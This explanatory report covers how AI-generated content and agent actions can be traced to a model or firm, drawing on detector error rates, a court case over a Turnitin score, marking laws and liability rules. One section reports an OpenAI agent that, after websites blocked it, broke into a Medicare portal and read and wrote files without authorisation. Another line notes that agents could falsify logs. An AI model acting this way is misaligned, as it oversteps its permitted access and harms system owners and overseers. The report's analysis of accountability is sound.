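If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes F ten times as large as M, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

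The law mostly states its standards of proof in words. In a civil case in England or the United States, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, which matches the 50% threshold. American lawyers call this standard a preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally decline to express as a percentage.

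The table applies these ideas to six uses of attribution. The 50% threshold for civil claims reflects the law, but the others are suggestions based on the likely harm from each kind of mistake. Each threshold applies to all the evidence combined. The last column shows the highest false positive rate a test could have and still meet the threshold if it were the only evidence, the probability started at 1 in 20, and the test never missed a true match.

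| Use | Who has to be named | Standard of proof | Threshold | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research statistics | Models or developers, across many texts | None | None for a single text | Any, if known |
| Platform labels | Often nobody, only that AI was involved | The platform's own rules | 90% | 0.6% |
| Academic discipline | The student | The institution's own rules | 95% | 0.28% |
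| Civil claims | The person or firm that has to pay | More likely than not | 50% | 5.3% |
| Regulatory fines | The firm that broke the rule | Depends on the law and country | 95% | 0.28% |
| Criminal cases | The accused person or company | Beyond reasonable doubt | 99% | 0.05% |

Even a low false positive rate can produce many mistakes on a large platform. At a rate of 0.6%, a platform that checked ten million posts made without AI would mislabel 60,000 of them. For academic discipline, the suggested threshold is far above a preponderance of the evidence because missing one AI-written essay does little harm, while a false finding can stay on a student's record.

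Research statistics are different because a researcher can correct for errors without knowing which texts they affect. Suppose a classifier names A for a share h of A's own texts and a share f of everyone else's. If it names A for a share s of a large collection, A's true share is

(s − f) / (h − f)

On paraphrased texts, Armstrong's word-frequency classifier had an h of 53.1% and, if its errors were spread evenly, an f of 7.8%. If it attributed 20% of a collection to A, A's true share would be about 27%. A classifier much too weak to support an accusation can therefore give a useful estimate. For style transfer, however, the corresponding figures are 29.0% and 11.8%, and the same 20% would mean a true share of 48%. To estimate A's share, a researcher therefore has to know how people edited the collection, but doesn't need to be sure which model wrote each text.

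Loose labels may also be good enough for counting incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, records who developed and who deployed each system. Its *Government of Australia* page includes a case in which reviewers of grant applications reportedly put them into tools "such as ChatGPT". The page lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, although the reviewers chose to use the tools in this way. A regulator couldn't fine OpenAI on that basis.

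### A 100% AI score in a New York court

In November 2024, a professor at Adelphi University in New York State gave a zero to an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student, and reported him for misconduct. Turnitin, a service that checks student work, had given the essay an AI score of 100%. The university upheld the report and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby challenged the finding in court, and the judge annulled it and ordered the university to clear his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

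A score of 100% means that Turnitin's software classified all of the text it assessed as AI-generated, not that there was a 100% chance that AI wrote it.

The score doesn't identify a tool either. The professor named Grammarly, a writing assistant, in his report because he understood Newby to have said that he used it. Newby disputed this and, according to Newsday, said he had told the professor about grammatical help from a tutor. Even a clear admission that he used Grammarly wouldn't have shown whether it created the essay or only edited it, because Grammarly can both generate text and correct grammar.

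One of Marber's several reasons for the decision was an email the professor sent Newby after the university upheld the report. The professor wrote that he had expected the academic integrity office to decide for itself, and he encouraged Newby to contest the result. Marber found that this email at least weakened the accusation.

The university had also broken its own rules. Its code of conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, a meaningful opportunity to be heard, and findings based on a preponderance of the relevant information. Newby didn't get the chance to consult an adviser, and the official who ruled against him also rejected his appeal. That official never considered the results from two other detectors that had classified the essay as human-written. Those results didn't prove that Newby wrote it, since different detectors can make the same errors, but the official couldn't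 judge the preponderance of the information without weighing them.

Marber did not decide whether Newby used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he did not. Marber also did not assess Turnitin's accuracy or set an error rate for detectors. LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* presents the case as one about fair process.

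The case also shows that a finding can do a lot of harm even when the penalty is small. Newby only had to attend a workshop, but CBS News reported that a second alleged offence could have meant expulsion. EdScoop, an education technology news site, reported that his family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs. Saved drafts of the essay would probably have been better evidence for either side than another detector result, because they could show how the text developed.

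### What the law requires providers to mark

Some laws now require AI companies to create evidence when their systems generate an output. The most far-reaching is the European Union's AI Act, which in Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

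The mark that the EU AI Act requires on AI-generated content has to show that the content is artificial, but it doesn't have to name the model. It must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out ways to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, which adds no duties beyond those in the act.

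Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input. In the press statement example, A's provider would have to mark the first draft. B's provider might not have to mark the polished version, if replacing one word in five counts as standard editing. The officer's rewriting wouldn't breach Article 50(2) even if it destroyed A's mark, because the duty to mark falls on the provider.

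According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, guidance on the article also excludes AI-generated translations, source code, short outputs and intermediate outputs in a closed production process from the duty, although the final output still needs a mark. If several models work on a document within such a process, the law may therefore require a mark only from the last one. But if an earlier model supplied the content, an investigator needs that model's mark.

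Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems, to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The rule for text doesn't apply if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A press office that reviews its statement and takes editorial responsibility for it therefore doesn't have to label it. Readers may not learn that AI was involved, but they know which organisation to hold responsible.

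California's AI Transparency Act goes further in requiring that the source be named. It covers providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more kinds of content but require less detail about the system.

| Law | Content covered | What the hidden mark must identify | Protection against later editing |
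|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Text, images, audio and video | That AI generated or altered the content | The mark must be robust, as far as technically feasible |
| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio and video | The provider, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier | The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible |
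| China's labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | That the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a reference number | Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge the label |

The version number that California's law requires would help investigators distinguish closely related models, which they often can't do from style or pixels alone. But the requirement doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help with the press statement. The law does cover content that a system alters, so if A makes a picture and B edits it, B's provider has to add its own disclosure. A person who then retouches the picture in ordinary software has no similar duty.

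China's measures handle uncertainty by requiring platforms to label files according to the evidence that they are AI-generated. If a file's metadata shows that it is AI-generated, the platform tells users so. If there is no such metadata but the uploader says the file is AI-generated, the platform tells users that it may be. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI content. This is a sensible way to handle edited files, because if editing removes the metadata, the platform makes a weaker claim instead of presenting a guess as fact. The measures also let providers supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a log, including information about the recipient, for at least six months.

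### What a claimant has to prove about a defective product

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) partly determines who pays for harm, which marking laws don't address. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work.

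The directive makes it easier for claimants to get evidence that a company holds. Those who present a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

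These presumptions don't establish which company's product was involved, so attribution still matters. A claimant who can't identify a responsible firm in the EU can ask the seller to name one, and the seller becomes liable if it doesn't within a month. This rule works for a product with a chain of sales, but not for an anonymous text with no known seller.

The directive wouldn't cover the false figure in the press statement, because it doesn't treat information as a product or cover damage to a reputation. It would more likely cover an AI system that wrongly deleted someone's family photos. If another company had substantially modified that system and then sold it, that company would count as a manufacturer too. Editing an AI system can therefore make someone liable under the directive, while editing its output doesn't.

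### Tracing an agent's actions

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, to complete a task. Many of these actions contain little or no text that a classifier could use to identify the model. But an action often passes through several computers that keep records of it.

Suppose the press office lets an agent publish statements on its website, and the agent publishes one before anyone has approved it. An investigator could trace the action in four steps:

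1. The website's log shows which account published the statement and when.
2. The office's records show that it gave the account's access key to the agent and not to a member of staff.
3. The agent service's log shows the matching request, the agent's instructions and the steps it took.
4. That log, or the model provider's, shows which model version chose to publish.

The officer's later edits do not affect these records, so the investigator can still trace who published the first version even if someone rewrites the whole statement.

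Each step can fail. If staff share the agent's account, the website's log can't show whether one of them or the agent acted. An agent that works in an employee's browser may appear under the employee's name. One agent may also give part of the task to another, so the agent with the access key isn't the one that made the decision. The service's log may record the model it requested, but Parikh's audit found that a host can serve a different one. Anyone who can change a log, including an agent with enough access, could make it misleading.

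The AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. According to Usercentrics, these requirements will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Even then, the act will not require logging for many ordinary office AI agents.

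### How OpenAI's agent was linked to the Medicare breach

Attribution can depend heavily on a company's own records, as shown by the first known case of an AI agent breaking into an Australian government system. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. After websites repeatedly blocked it, the agent found a way into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Albanese said there was no evidence at that stage that it had reached anyone's personal information.

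Albanese said the access happened on 18 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament, puts it at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI itself identified the agent. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company was rechecking past activity because of an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

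Services Australia read the email on 11 September and confirmed four days later that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described. The confirmation supported OpenAI's account but didn't independently show whose agent had used the weakness. According to the email, the agent needed no private account or password, so there was no login to trace. In Information Age's timeline, the agency began investigating only after it read the email.

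Albanese announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

An admission like this is strong evidence, since a company has little reason to take the blame for someone else's breach. But the method works only if the company keeps its logs, searches them and reports what it finds. Outsiders can sometimes make the connection too. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, used targets, tactics and timing to link some related activity to OpenAI, but the comparison was with agents that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own.

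The delay also shows why it matters how long companies keep logs. OpenAI found the breach about eight weeks after it happened. If the company had deleted its records after 30 days, it might never have made the connection, but keeping them for six months would have been long enough.

The Australian government later accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one recommendation is to consider making it mandatory to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government hasn't yet imposed this requirement, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant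 penalties.

### Giving agents identifiers

An agent could also identify itself whenever it contacts another system. Chan and colleagues proposed this in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own identifier, just as each aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. Other parties could use the identifier to look up information about the system, including whom to contact if it malfunctions.

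*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses the related problem of showing that an agent is acting for a particular person and within that person's permission. It extends the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The user authorises the agent, which then presents a signed credential that links it to the user and lists what it may do. A website can then record that "agent 7 acted for this user" instead of only the user's name.

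Such a credential would solve the problem of the employee's browser in the press office example. It wouldn't necessarily have identified the agent in the Medicare case, which got in without an account. To identify that agent, OpenAI would have had to attach an identifier to every request that left its systems, including those from internal tests. Even then, the identifier would show which firm to ask, but finding out why the agent acted as it did would still require the firm's logs.

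An operator who wants to avoid blame can leave the identifier off or copy someone else's. Signatures make copying difficult, and websites can refuse agents without a valid credential, but only if the sites can tell that a visitor is an agent. Identifiers also create a privacy risk. If an agent used the same one everywhere, websites could combine their records and track its user. A different identifier for each session would reduce this risk, as long as the provider kept a protected record of which user each one belonged to.

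### Whether someone has to name the model

Some people might conclude from the Medicare case that naming the firm is enough. Albanese referred to the system only as "an internal model", yet he knew which firm's chief executive to call. Unlike a model, the firm that runs it can pay compensation, apologise and appear in court. The firm can also decide whether to keep using the model.

An organisation that publishes content in its own name is usually answerable for it, whichever software it used. The editorial exception in Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act applies this idea by accepting a responsible publisher in place of a label. If publishers could escape blame by naming a model, they would have less reason to check its output. Holding the publisher responsible also makes attribution much easier, since the publisher is often named on the page.

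A possible Australian offence of "failure to prevent" would take this approach further. Under Australia's existing offence for foreign bribery, a company can be guilty when an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI could require proof that an agent belonged to the company and that the company's precautions were inadequate, but nobody would have to identify the model version.

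Holding the publisher responsible fails when the publisher is unknown, can't pay or has no control over the cause. A small business may take reasonable care and still publish a model's false claim, while the same model gives that claim to thousands of other customers. Punishing each business separately wouldn't fix the model. A regulator that wants the developer to correct the fault or withdraw the model has to know which model and version produced the claim.

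Naming only the publisher can also divide responsibility unfairly among the firms involved. Suppose A generates the false figure in the press statement, the officer fails to check it, and a contractor loses $100,000 of business. A court then finds the press office 70% legally responsible and A's provider 30%.

If the office and the provider are jointly and severally liable, the contractor can collect the whole $100,000 from either of them. If the office pays, it can recover $30,000 from the provider only if it proves that the figure came from A. If each party is liable only for its own share, the contractor needs that proof to collect more than the office's $70,000. Joint liability therefore moves the attribution problem from the injured person to the firms that used or supplied the model, which makes sense because they are more likely to have the logs. The Product Liability Directive makes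 firms jointly and severally liable when two or more are liable for the same damage.

Liability would still depend on what each contributor did. If the officer had typed the false figure and A had only worked on the text around it, A's provider would have a good argument that it owed nothing. A rule that made every contributor liable would make model B's provider pay for polishing a sentence it had no reason to doubt.

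Courts have sometimes allowed claims when nobody could tell which of several parties caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion at the same time, and he couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman couldn't identify which company had made the harmful drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. The same court allowed her to claim from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

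These solutions don't transfer easily to AI models. Both hunters had been careless, and the drug companies had all sold the same drug. But if an investigator knows only that the false figure came from either A or C, one of those models didn't produce it, and its provider may have done nothing wrong. Dividing damages by market share would make a popular model's provider pay for other companies' mistakes.

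It would be fairer to put the risk on whoever should have kept the missing record. If a law required the press office to log which model drafted its statements, and it didn't, the office could bear the provider's share as well. If the provider had deleted a log it had a duty to keep, the court could presume that its model supplied the figure unless the provider proved otherwise. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts similarly presume that a product is defective if the company withholds evidence. Extending this to attribution would give firms a reason to keep records, but lawmakers would have to limit what firms kept, because the logs also contain private prompts from people unconnected to the dispute.
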